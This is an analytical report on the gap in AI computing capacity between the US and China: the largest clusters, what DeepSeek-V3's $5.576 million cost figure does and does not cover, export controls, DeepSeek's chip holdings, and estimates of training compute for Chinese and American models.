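The size of the largest US cluster has grown faster than Pilz and colleagues projected. Since August 2024 it has doubled about every seven months, or grown 3.3 times a year, according to Epoch AI. It was 760,000 H100e at the end of May 2026, about 50% above their projection for June. By November, Colossus 2 had passed the 1 million H100e projected for June 2027, and Epoch AI puts it at 1.11 million.

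| Date | Largest US site (H100e) | Largest known site in China (H100e) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 3,500 (Summit) | 6,000 (Sunway OceanLight) | 0.6 |
| November 2025 | 370,000 (Fairwater Atlanta) | 66,000 (Alibaba Zhangbei) | 5.6 |
| January 2026 | 470,000 (New Carlisle) | 130,000 (Alibaba Zhangbei) | 3.6 |
| November 2026 | 1.11 million (Colossus 2) | 123,000 (VNET Bayin) | 9 |
| January 2028, projected | 3.7 million (Meta Hyperion) | 388,000 (VNET Bayin) | 9.5 |

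The 2021 figures are for scientific supercomputers at 16-bit precision, and Pilz and colleagues weren't sure that OceanLight's processors should count as AI chips. Still, before the export controls, China had a system that at least rivaled the world's largest.

The January 2026 figure for Alibaba's site at Zhangbei is also doubtful. At 130,000 H100e, the site would be larger than VNET Bayin, but Cottier and Bye don't include it among the sites likely to match Horinger. If the site was still at 66,000, the ratio in January was about 7 and grew less afterward. On either figure, the American lead grew during 2026, as Amodei had expected.

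Whether the gap keeps growing depends on which Chinese site is used for the comparison. If the largest American cluster continues to double in size every seven months, it will grow about sixfold in the 18 months after August 2026. Horinger is due to grow by a factor of only 1.7, so the ratio between them would rise from 14 to 1 to about 47 to 1. The American sites that Epoch AI tracks are projected to grow more slowly, reaching 3.7 million H100e in January 2028, which would make the ratio 26 to 1.

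VNET Bayin is growing much faster. Epoch AI expects it to reach 388,000 H100e in the third quarter of 2027, which would keep the ratio between the two countries' largest sites at 9 or 10. Meeting that forecast depends on chip supply as well as construction. The extra 265,000 H100e equal 30% of the AI computing capacity Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026, and many other Chinese companies want those chips. McGuire warned that exports of 3 million H200s could let China build some of the world's largest AI data centres, but few of those chips have reached the mainland.

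All of these figures are for sites, which may contain more than one cluster. Epoch AI generally counts buildings less than 10 kilometres apart as one data centre, whether or not a network connects them. Some of the largest American and Chinese sites may therefore be less useful for a single training run than their totals suggest.

### Reports of larger clusters in China

In July 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Chinese developer Z.ai had started up a 1 GW data centre that uses only Chinese chips. At Horinger's ratio of compute to power, a full gigawatt would provide about 480,000 H100e, more than 40% of Colossus 2. It would also take about 665,000 Ascend chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips*, Huawei shipped around 812,000 AI chips in all of 2025, and China can put up a 1 GW building much faster than it can make the chips to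 fill it.

One start-up is very unlikely to have obtained four-fifths of a year's chip production. The gigawatt figure is more likely the site's planned capacity or its electricity supply, with chips in only a small part of it. When Cottier and Bye searched China's main data-centre hubs four months later, they didn't name Z.ai's site among those likely to match Horinger's 170 MW.

More credibly, Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, reported that it had trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, about 48 billion of them active. Cunningham estimated that the run took about 10^25 FLOP, based on the active parameter count and the 35 trillion training tokens.

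He inferred the type of chip from its memory. Meituan said that its accelerators had less memory than an Nvidia H800, which has 80 gigabytes. That rules out the Ascend 910C and 950 but fits the 910B, which has 64 gigabytes. If the chips achieved 30% of their peak speed while working, 50,000 of them could finish the run in about 33 days, including time lost to failures and restarts. Meituan hasn't disclosed how long the run took or how efficient it was, but nothing in its account looks impossible.

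Judging by the claim, a Chinese company can probably keep tens of thousands of domestic chips working together. The cluster is small by American standards. At about 0.34 H100e per 910B, it equals 17,000 H100e, which is a sixth of Colossus when it started up in 2024 and about 1.5% of Colossus 2.

Chip counts can also mislead when the chips aren't in one place. Earlier reports from China described "fake" 10,000-chip clusters, which their owners presented as single systems although the chips were spread over several sites. Pilz and colleagues encountered a similar problem with Chinese computing zones that published one total for several separate campuses.

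Some planned clusters may never have been built. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* described one proposed site with 80,500 of the GPUs. If these were H100s and H200s, the site would have been about as large as Horinger is now, but export controls barred Nvidia from selling those chips to China.

### Clusters outside China

The strongest evidence against a ninefold gap comes from Malaysia. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* estimates that a campus in Johor has Nvidia H100s and B300s totaling 584,000 H100e. That is almost five times the compute of the largest known site in China and just over half that of Colossus 2. Epoch AI doesn't know who owns the chips.

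ByteDance may be using much of Nusajaya's compute. The estimate for the site is close to the 625,000 H100e that Grunewald expected for the cluster that Oracle and ByteDance share in Southeast Asia. But Nikkei Asia's *Malaysia's data center boom* places ByteDance at a different site in Johor, the Sedenak Tech Park, so Nusajaya may not be that cluster. If a Chinese company uses all of Nusajaya, the largest cluster used by an American developer is about 1.9 times the size of the largest used by a Chinese developer. If it uses half, the ratio is 3.8.

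These chips are also better for training than Huawei's. Blablová and Rahman expected Chinese developers to keep training on Western chips where they could. Amodei's prediction of a widening gap therefore holds for clusters in China, but perhaps not for clusters that Chinese companies can rent.

Under the new American rule on remote access, a Chinese tenant at Nusajaya would lose almost all of its capacity there unless the operator gets a licence by mid-February 2027.

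### Training across several sites

A developer without one very large cluster can try to link several smaller ones. Pilz and colleagues write that Google and OpenAI reportedly did this for Gemini 1.0 and GPT-4.5, and they expected the practice to spread as single sites ran short of power. The team behind a Chinese test network that connects 40 cities claims it achieves 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre, according to *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a blog post by the data-centre contractor Introl.

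Even a perfect network would only let China use the chips it already has, and not necessarily all of them. Cunningham notes that chips from Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese designers use different software, communication systems and number formats, so developers can't simply combine them in one tightly synchronised run.

American companies can link their sites too. Amazon's New Carlisle and Madison campuses, which both serve Anthropic, have about 1.3 million H100e combined, according to Epoch AI's estimates and projections. As each country linked more sites, the comparison would move closer to one of national totals, where the American lead in owned chips is about 17 to 1, wider than the gap between the largest sites.

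### Did China pool its compute?

By early December 2026 there was no public sign that China had begun pooling its compute in one national project. Companies were still building data centres separately, often in the same places. The Inner Mongolian city of Ulanqab had attracted 84 data-centre projects by the end of 2025, according to Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026), and Alibaba, Huawei, Apple and DeepSeek all had computing facilities there.

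DeepSeek would be an obvious candidate to lead a national project, but its known share of Huawei's chips is small. In a leaked transcript of a meeting with investors, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei accelerators. If they are 910Cs, that is about 12,000 H100e, a tenth of the compute at VNET Bayin. DeepSeek also has Nvidia chips, and it is reportedly planning a 1 GW campus of its own in Ulanqab. Part of the campus should open by the end of 2027, according to The Energy Mag's *DeepSeek Plans 1-Gigawatt AI Data Center in Inner Mongolia*.

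The Chinese government has taken some steps towards coordination. In its March 2026 work report, it called for "ultra-large" computing clusters, according to Global Neighbours' *China's AI Boom Is Rewiring Its Power Grid*. Officials are also drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a national network of AI data centres. Tom's Hardware's *China drafts $295 billion plan to build a national AI data center* reports that the state carriers China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the sites and link them into a single computing grid by 2028.

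This computing grid is the closest thing to the pooling that the AI Futures Project forecast, but it would come later. It would also distribute many customers' jobs among data centres, whereas the forecast was for one project with most of the country's compute. The existing national platform can direct work to only about 110,000 H100e.

A secret project is possible, since satellite images don't show who is using a building. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI finds sites mainly through company announcements, news reports, databases and social media, so it could miss one that nobody had mentioned. But a project of the forecast size would be hard to supply with chips. Ten per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2026 would be about 5.2 million H100e. Chinese companies probably use only 4 million to 6 million in all, including chips they rent abroad, so the project would need nearly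 all of them.

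## What does the DeepSeek-V3 cost figure show about Chinese compute?

In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a model close to the best American ones of the time, and reported that training it had cost $5.576 million. The figure is believable, but it covers only the estimated cost of renting the chips for one training run, so it is a poor guide to DeepSeek's total compute and can't be used to estimate China's. Many commentators nevertheless concluded that Chinese developers needed far less compute than anyone had thought. Nvidia's share price fell by about 17% after DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, in January 2025.

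### How DeepSeek calculated the cost

In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek calculated the cost by multiplying the hours its H800 chips ran by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Nearly all of those hours went into pre-training, the main stage of training, rather than the post-training that shapes how the model answers.

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
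| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer documents | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The training-compute formula provides a check on the reported chip-hours. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The run therefore took 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13), or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. To do that in 2.664 million chip-hours, each chip had to average 0.34 petaFLOP per second. That is about a third of the H800's peak speed with 16-bit numbers, which is ordinary for a large cluster. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the H800's peak speed is twice as high, and the chips averaged only about a sixth of that peak.

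DeepSeek's engineers later published measurements that fit the same total. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) puts training compute at 250 billion FLOP per token. The formula gives 222 billion, partly because it omits the arithmetic that relates tokens to one another. The paper also reports that DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that speed, training on 14.8 trillion tokens takes 54 days, or 2.67 million chip-hours.

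These numbers all come from DeepSeek, so their agreement shows only that its account is consistent. Outsiders can verify the size of the model, because DeepSeek published the parameters, but they can't verify the number of tokens, as Amodei pointed out. Still, the reported token count would have to be far too low for pre-training to have cost $30 million. At the same efficiency, that would have taken about 83 trillion tokens, two and a half times as many as DeepSeek reported using for its much larger V4 model in 2026.

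### What the figure leaves out

DeepSeek stated in the report that the total excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. Those experiments can use far more compute than the final run. Cunningham thinks the final run may take a fifth or less of a development programme's compute. If so, all the computing for V3 would have cost at least $28 million at the same hourly rate.

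The total also leaves out the work that went into some of V3's training data. During post-training, DeepSeek used a model from its R1 series to teach V3 to reason, and the 5,000 chip-hours in the table can't include training that model.

The cost figure also excludes staff. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis for SemiAnalysis, put the company's workforce at about 150 and reported that it allegedly offered promising candidates more than $1.3 million. Even at an average of $100,000 each, 150 employees would cost $15 million a year, almost three times the cost of the run.

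DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres, so it also had to buy the chips. Patel and colleagues estimated that its servers, with some 50,000 chips, cost about $1.6 billion, or $32,000 per chip. At that average, the 2,048 chips in the V3 cluster cost about $65 million, nearly twelve times the reported training cost. The hourly rent covers only the two months or so that the cluster spent training V3.

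DeepSeek's later cost figure for R1 covers even less. In September 2025, its R1 paper in *Nature* put the training cost at $294,000. At $2 an hour, that pays for 147,000 chip-hours, or three days on the V3 cluster. The figure covers turning V3 into a reasoning model, mostly by reinforcement learning, and excludes training V3 itself. Adding V3's final run brings the total to $5.87 million, which still excludes the research behind either model, the staff and the purchase of the chips.

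DeepSeek's original January 2025 paper on R1 gave no compute figure. Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek had left it out deliberately, because it would show that the company had more chips than people believed. If the *Nature* figure is right, the final R1 training was much too small to show that. The figure fits better with Amodei's guess at the time that R1 was "probably very cheap" to make from V3. He argued that developers had only just begun to use reinforcement learning in this way, so raising spending on it from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for huge gains.

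### Did V3 show that compute matters less?

V3 did need much less compute than some models of similar ability. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares it with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million H100 chip-hours, eleven times as many as V3. Nearly all of that difference comes from V3's mixture-of-experts design. Llama uses all 405 billion parameters for every token, and by Zhao and colleagues' count it needs 2,448 billion FLOP per token, about ten times as many as V3.

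Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute, and Amodei thought V3 did not beat the usual rate of improvement. He disclosed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which his company Anthropic had trained 9 to 12 months earlier, had cost "a few $10M's". He judged that V3 came close to the performance of American models 7 to 10 months older and cost a good deal less, though the difference in cost was much smaller than people were suggesting.

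He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year, so a model as good as Sonnet should have cost about a quarter as much by the time DeepSeek trained V3. He also thought doubling V3's compute would have made it as good as Sonnet, which halves the expected cost again, to about an eighth of Sonnet's. V3's $5.6 million cost is that low only if Sonnet cost at least $45 million.

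The result depends heavily on the guessed rate of cost decline. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 was exactly on trend if costs were falling by a factor of 2.7 a year, and cheaper than expected if they were falling more slowly. A 2020 paper from Amodei's team put the gain from better algorithms at only 1.68 times a year, although that figure leaves out better hardware and more efficient use of it. Amodei also had a commercial interest in playing down a competitor, and nobody outside Anthropic can check what Sonnet cost. His argument that V3 did not break sharply with the trend is still reasonable, because even at the slower rates V3 cost only a few times less than expected.

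V3 also fit the known relationship between a model's size, its data and its compute. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies a general formula to a model with V3's parameter count and gets 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours, within about 12% of what DeepSeek reported. The match is partly luck, because the formula relies on a rule of thumb for how much text to use. But it gives no sign that DeepSeek had found a way to avoid the usual need for compute.

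Cheaper training doesn't have to reduce the demand for chips, either. American companies could use the methods in DeepSeek's report on bigger clusters. Amodei expected them to spend the savings on training better models, because better models are so valuable. Patel and colleagues reported that the price of using H100s and H200s rose after DeepSeek's releases, which is evidence against a sudden global surplus of chips. DeepSeek itself used about three times as much compute to pre-train the largest V4 model as it had for V3.

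### Had the export controls failed?

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that controls meant to slow China down might be speeding it up, because they pushed Chinese engineers to get more out of limited resources. This view was common in the week after R1's release.

V3 is a poor test of the export controls as they stood in late 2024, because DeepSeek trained it on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until the US tightened the rules in October 2023. Allen testified to the House science committee that former officials had realised by December 2022 that these sales would undermine the policy. Nvidia's disclosed sales to China exceeded $9 billion in the year to the end of October 2023. V3 is good evidence that the first version of the rules had a serious gap.

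There is also direct evidence that restrictions limited DeepSeek. Zhao and colleagues write that DeepSeek's network could have connected 16,384 chips, but that the company installed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints". In 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said that money was not the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Both statements serve DeepSeek's interest in buying more American chips, but the cluster was small compared with the 100,000 chips that xAI had by then put into Colossus.

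The claim that scarcity made DeepSeek more inventive is harder to assess. Much of its engineering dealt with the slow links between its chips, so the export controls clearly influenced what its engineers worked on. Amodei denied that the controls were the main cause of the innovation and credited the engineers' talent. American laboratories also have strong reasons to save compute, and according to Patel and colleagues, the leading ones had already been training with 8-bit numbers for some time. Even if scarcity did help, DeepSeek could have used the same methods to train a larger model with more chips.

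Whether the export controls failed depends on what they were supposed to do. If the aim was to keep China from building any model near the frontier, V3 shows that they failed. Amodei argued that they were designed to stop China from getting millions of chips, not a few tens of thousands. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* predicts that controls will at best slow and disrupt China's efforts to build an alternative to Nvidia and TSMC. A model trained on 2,048 chips is not evidence against either of these weaker claims.

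### Did DeepSeek hide a stockpile of chips?

Other readers thought $5.6 million was too low to be true and suspected that DeepSeek was hiding a much larger fleet. Patel and colleagues believed that it had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, and had ordered many more H20s. They estimated $944 million in operating costs on top of the $1.6 billion for servers. DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it, and the two used them for trading, research and serving customers as well as for training. High-Flyer had bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, before any export controls.

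This fleet, worth about 24,500 H100e if the remaining chips were H20s, was 0.3% of Dean's estimate of the world's stock at the end of 2024. The AI Futures Project wrote that DeepSeek "barely has 1%", which is about three times too high on these figures. It also contrasted the reported $6 million with a "real cost" of about $1.6 billion. But $1.6 billion is the price of a whole fleet, which could train many models and do other work for years, so it is not the cost of V3. Commentators made the opposite mistake in January 2025, when they treated the $5.6 million reported for V3 as the cost of DeepSeek.

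A fleet of this size is compatible with DeepSeek's account of V3. The 20,000 H800s and H100s alone would provide 175 million chip-hours a year, and V3 used 1.6% of that. Hidden chips wouldn't have made the run much more expensive, because with twice as many chips working equally well, DeepSeek would have finished in half the time and used the same number of chip-hours.

Whether DeepSeek obtained some of its chips illegally is a separate question. American rules had barred H100 sales to China since the chip's release, so Amodei thought any that DeepSeek had must have been smuggled. But Nvidia said DeepSeek's advances were "fully export control compliant". The figure of 10,000 H100s comes only from SemiAnalysis, and V3's training didn't require them.

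### The leaked investor meeting

More detail about DeepSeek's chips emerged in July 2026, when an apparent record of a four-hour meeting between Liang and investors spread online. The business news service Yicai saw minutes, but according to Zhang, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, neither Liang nor the company had confirmed that they were authentic. Momentum Works' *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting* (2026) translates selected answers from an unofficial recording, which Liang hasn't confirmed either.

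The record is probably mostly genuine. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reported that DeepSeek suspended its second funding round days after the comments spread, which a company would be less likely to do if the comments were invented. But the accounts all describe the same meeting, so they don't corroborate one another's numbers. Liang was also asking investors for money, which gave him a reason to stress how short of chips he was.

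According to the minutes, DeepSeek had compute equivalent to about 20,000 Nvidia "H-series" chips, most of it delivered in the previous two months. Liang attributed all the differences between Chinese and American AI, even in talent and applications, to computing resources. He reportedly thought DeepSeek was getting results comparable to its American rivals' with a twentieth of their compute, but 12 to 18 months later. He isn't a neutral source, but he evidently didn't share the view that his company had made compute unimportant.

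ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* identifies the 16,000 chips that Huawei allocated to DeepSeek as Ascend 950s. That would make them equivalent to about 8,000 H100e, rather than the 12,000 if they were 910Cs. Liang said that China's big internet companies needed Huawei's chips more than he did, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". If the quotation is accurate, it is the nearest thing to an admission that DeepSeek gets chips in breach of American rules, though it gives no number and refers to 2026.

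| Date | Reported chips | Approximate H100e | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 10,000 A100s | 3,100 | SemiAnalysis |
| Late 2024 | 2,048 H800s, for V3 only | 2,048 | DeepSeek |
| January 2025 | 50,000 Hopper chips | 24,500, if 30,000 were H20s | SemiAnalysis |
| Mid-2026 | Equivalent of 20,000 H-series chips | 20,000, if H100s or H200s | Unconfirmed minutes |
| Mid-2026 | 16,000 Ascend 950s, perhaps part of the 20,000 | 8,000 | Unconfirmed minutes |

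The minutes are hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's estimate. If most of the 20,000 had only just arrived, DeepSeek had fewer than 10,000 H-series equivalents earlier in 2026, less than half of what SemiAnalysis thought it had in January 2025. Liang may have left out chips that belonged to High-Flyer or understated what DeepSeek had, or SemiAnalysis may have counted H20s that were ordered but never arrived. Neither source supports the idea that DeepSeek secretly had about as many chips as the big American laboratories. At V3's efficiency, even 8,000 H800s could have pre-trained the largest V4 model in about six weeks.

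Liang's remarks about cost also show how little the V3 accounting method covers. He reportedly said that the largest American models had about 800 billion active parameters, and that DeepSeek couldn't afford to train one even if it spent all its new funding on compute. DeepSeek had just raised about $7.4 billion. Training a model of that size on 33 trillion tokens would take about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, 48 times as much as V3. At V3's cost per FLOP, renting the compute would cost only about $260 million, less than 4% of what DeepSeek had raised.

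Unless Liang was exaggerating, he must have been counting much more than the final run, such as experiments, post-training and the purchase of a suitable cluster. Time would also be a problem, because with 20,000 chips as fast as H800s, the run would occupy DeepSeek's whole fleet for about nine months.

### Which chips trained V4?

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026. The introduction to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the size of the models and the amount of training text but, unlike V3's introduction, no chip-hours or cost, so there is no V4 counterpart to V3's $5.576 million figure.

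V4's release raised hopes that China could now train leading models without American chips. DeepSeek had adapted the model to Huawei's hardware, and Huawei announced that its Ascend 950 systems would fully support it, according to Reuters' *China Tech Firms Scramble for Huawei AI Chips after DeepSeek V4 Launch*. But supporting a finished model means being able to run it, a much smaller achievement than training it. According to the V4 report, DeepSeek tested its method for overlapping communication with computation on both Nvidia and Ascend chips and found that it sped up inference by 1.5 to 1.73 times.

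Cunningham writes that Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had used Ascends for some of V4's training, but that Huawei hadn't specified which stage. He concludes that 16,000 Ascends could handle DeepSeek's inference and much of its post-training, which consists largely of generating and scoring answers. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a paper on post-training the V4 models on a large Ascend system, also suggests that Huawei's chips can handle post-training. Neither source shows that DeepSeek used Ascends for pre-training. If the leaked minutes are right about the delivery dates, most of DeepSeek's new hardware probably arrived too late for that.

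The best evidence on pre-training points to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States doesn't allow companies to export to China. This evidence comes from Will DePue, a former OpenAI employee according to PC Format's *DeepSeek i Kimi na układach Blackwell* (2026). A developer fills a model with starting values, which training then gradually changes. DePue recovered traces of these values from published models and searched for the hardware and settings that would reproduce them.

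Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* reports that six models released since April 2026 by DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies match the fingerprint of Blackwell chips. Earlier models from the same companies match the older Hopper generation. The paper confirms the match on actual Blackwell chips for DeepSeek's V4-Flash (the smaller V4 model) and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. American officials and reporters had already alleged that DeepSeek and Moonshot used these chips, but had published no technical evidence.

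DePue's method identifies the hardware that created the starting values. As he acknowledges, this supports but doesn't prove the conclusion that DeepSeek also trained the model on Blackwell chips. DeepSeek could have created the values on a few Blackwell chips and trained the model on other hardware, but it would have had little reason to. This evidence is much better than the leaked minutes, because anyone with the published models and the right chips can repeat the test.

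The match can't show where the chips were or how many DeepSeek had. DeepSeek might have used smuggled chips in China or rented chips abroad. American rules largely didn't restrict such rentals until the remote-access rule of November 2026.

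## Did Chinese training runs fall behind in size as forecast?

The largest American training run of 2026 was probably tens of times the size of the largest Chinese run with published details, a bigger gap than the trends of early 2025 implied. At least one Chinese run has passed 10^25 FLOP, but none is known to have passed 10^26, which xAI reached in February 2025. It is harder to tell how fast the gap has grown, because the American figures are mostly outsiders' guesses.

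### Epoch AI's trend and what it implied

In January 2025 Epoch AI compared the growth of training compute in China and elsewhere. It started with a database of 2,361 models and counted a model as Chinese if at least one of its developers had its headquarters in China. In each group it kept only models that were among the ten largest to date when they came out. Of these, it kept the language and multimodal models released since 2018, which left 49 Chinese models and 60 others.

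Training compute had grown by a factor of 2.9 a year for the Chinese models since late 2021, and by a factor of 4.8 a year for the others. At its own growth rate, China would need about two years to reach the level the rest of the world had already reached. "The rest of the world" here mostly means the United States. Poleg finds in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute in Epoch AI's data on notable models.

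Another way of fitting the lines gave growth of 3.5 times a year in China and 4.3 elsewhere, and a lag of 1.5 years. This version scored slightly better on Epoch AI's main statistical criterion, but the difference was too small to choose between the two, and Epoch AI's tie-breaking rules favoured the first version.

Epoch AI did not forecast the gap, but its growth rates imply a forecast if they are extended. Two years of growth at 2.9 times a year is a factor of about 8.4, so that was the gap in January 2025. It would then widen by a factor of 4.8 / 2.9, or 1.66, each year:

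| Fit | Gap, January 2025 | Yearly widening | Extrapolated gap, January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 times a year in China, 4.8 elsewhere | 8.4 | 1.66 | 23 |
| 3.5 times a year in China, 4.3 elsewhere | 6.5 | 1.23 | 10 |

The extrapolation is sensitive to small changes in the growth rates. When Epoch AI looked only at the largest model at each date, it found growth of 3.1 times a year in China and 4.2 times elsewhere. With the same starting gap of 8.4 times, those rates give a gap of 15 times in January 2027.

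The gap was also smaller than "two years behind" suggests. Models outside China were growing faster, so they had been at the Chinese level only about 16 months earlier.

### The largest runs of 2025 and 2026

DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the larger of its two V4 models, is a good one to work through, because *DeepSeek-V4* gives both of the numbers that the formula needs. The model has 49 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 33 trillion tokens. The formula gives:

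6 × (4.9 × 10^10) × (3.3 × 10^13) = 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

The table does the same for other Chinese models and sets them beside the largest American runs for which anyone has published an estimate.

| Model | Released | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Status of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion (disclosed) | 14.8 trillion (disclosed) | 3.3 × 10^24 | Calculated |
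| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 32 billion (disclosed) | 15.5 trillion (disclosed) | 3.0 × 10^24 | Calculated |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 32 billion (as K2) | About 30.5 trillion (disclosed) | 5.9 × 10^24 | Calculated |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 49 billion (disclosed) | 33 trillion (disclosed) | 9.7 × 10^24 | Calculated |
| LongCat-2.0 | 2026 | 48 billion (disclosed) | 35 trillion (disclosed) | 1.0 × 10^25 | Calculated |
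| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 104 billion (disclosed) | 30 trillion (guessed) | 1.9 × 10^25 | Guessed |
| Grok 3 (US) | February 2025 | – | – | Over 10^26 | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Grok 4 (US) | July 2025 | – | – | 5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Claude Mythos 5 (US) | 2026 | 1.3 trillion (guessed) | – | 1.3 × 10^27 | Guessed |

Moonshot AI's report *Kimi K2* (2025) gives the figures for K2. Moonshot made K2.5 by continuing K2's training on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images, according to the announcement quoted in Willison's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), so the K2.5 total covers both stages.

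K3's active parameter count comes from its model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. Moonshot had not disclosed the training data at launch, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. K3's token count in the table is an assumption, set at about the number of tokens K2.5 had processed by the end of its training.

K3 almost certainly passed 10^25 FLOP, since it needed only 16 trillion tokens to do so, hardly more than K2 was trained on. The formula puts Meituan's LongCat-2.0 just above that threshold and V4-Pro just below it, but it isn't accurate enough to show that they fall on different sides. DeepSeek's engineers counted about 12% more operations per token for V3 than the formula gives. The same correction would put V4-Pro at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, though V4 uses less computation to relate tokens to one another, so its correction may be smaller.

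K3 is very unlikely to have reached 10^26 FLOP, because it would have needed about 160 trillion training tokens, ten times as many as K2. By contrast, Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models worldwide would exceed that level by the start of 2027.

Several large Chinese developers are missing from the table. For one of them, Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, spending gives an indirect upper limit on training compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final runs of the models Z.ai released between late 2024 and September 2025 took about 12% of the $216 million it had spent on research compute, or about $27 million. At the middle of their assumed ranges for chip prices and efficiency, that would buy about 10^25 FLOP for all those models together, so no GLM model from that period is likely to have exceeded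 that level.

Meituan's earlier LongCat-Flash is also an unlikely candidate. It has 27 billion active parameters, according to *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026), so it would have needed 62 trillion tokens to qualify, nearly twice as many as LongCat-2.0.

Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao are the more serious omissions, because both companies have far more chips than DeepSeek or Moonshot. One of them may have trained a larger model than K3. Any such model probably didn't have many times K3's 2.8 trillion total parameters, because The Next Web's *ByteDance is training a 10-trillion-parameter model to chase the frontier* counted K3 among the biggest Chinese models in August 2026.

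### Was the gap wider than 23 to 1?

The figure for Anthropic's model Mythos 5 comes from Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026), he works out how large a model the available chips could train and serve at a reasonable speed. He concludes that the largest American models of 2026 took about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP to pre-train, and that Mythos 5 is probably one of them.

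If he is right, Mythos 5 took about 70 times as much compute as K3 and about 130 times as much as V4-Pro or LongCat-2.0. The extrapolation from Epoch AI's trends gives a ratio of only 18 for July 2026, when K3 came out.

Some of the excess arises because the extrapolation uses lines fitted through each side's top ten models, whereas Mythos 5 is a single model that may be well above its line. If Epoch AI's projection of 30 models above 10^26 FLOP is about right, and nearly all of them are American, even the tenth-largest American run is at least ten times the size of V4-Pro. The top-ten gap would then be more than a factor of 10, and a factor of 23 is quite possible.

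Nesov's figure could also be badly wrong. A commenter on *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents*, who also puts Mythos 5 at 1.3 trillion active parameters, had guessed that K3 had 65 billion, but it has 104 billion. When a developer balances model size and data efficiently, training compute grows with the square of the active parameters, so a 1.6-fold error in parameters becomes about a 2.6-fold error in compute. An error of that size in either direction would mean that Mythos 5 took between 27 and 180 times as much compute as K3. Even the low end is slightly above the extrapolation, provided that K3 is China's largest run.

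The evidence that the gap has widened is weaker. Before Grok 3, Epoch AI's data included no model above 10^26 FLOP, so the largest run outside China in January 2025 was less than 30 times the size of V3. An increase in this ratio from 30 to 70 in 18 months would be close to what the trends implied.

But this comparison uses Epoch AI's estimate for the start and Nesov's for the end. Nesov thinks OpenAI had probably trained GPT-4o with about 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP by early 2024. The largest American run was then already about 55 times the size of V3 by his figures, so the rise to 70 is small. V3 may also not have been China's largest run at the time.

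Growth within single companies gives a better idea of the Chinese trend. DeepSeek's training compute grew 2.9 times in the 16 months from V3 to V4-Pro, or about 2.2 times a year. Moonshot's grew about sixfold in the year from K2 to K3, if the guess about K3's token count is right. Epoch AI's rate of 2.9 times a year is between these two rates.

American training runs may have grown more slowly than expected. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and it lists Grok 4 as the largest known run. At that rate, a run a year after Grok 4 would have used about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, nearly twice Nesov's guess for Mythos 5. If he is right, the gap between American and Chinese runs is large mainly because xAI and its American rivals were already far ahead by mid-2025. Grok 4 used about 170 times as much compute as K2, which came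 out in the same month.

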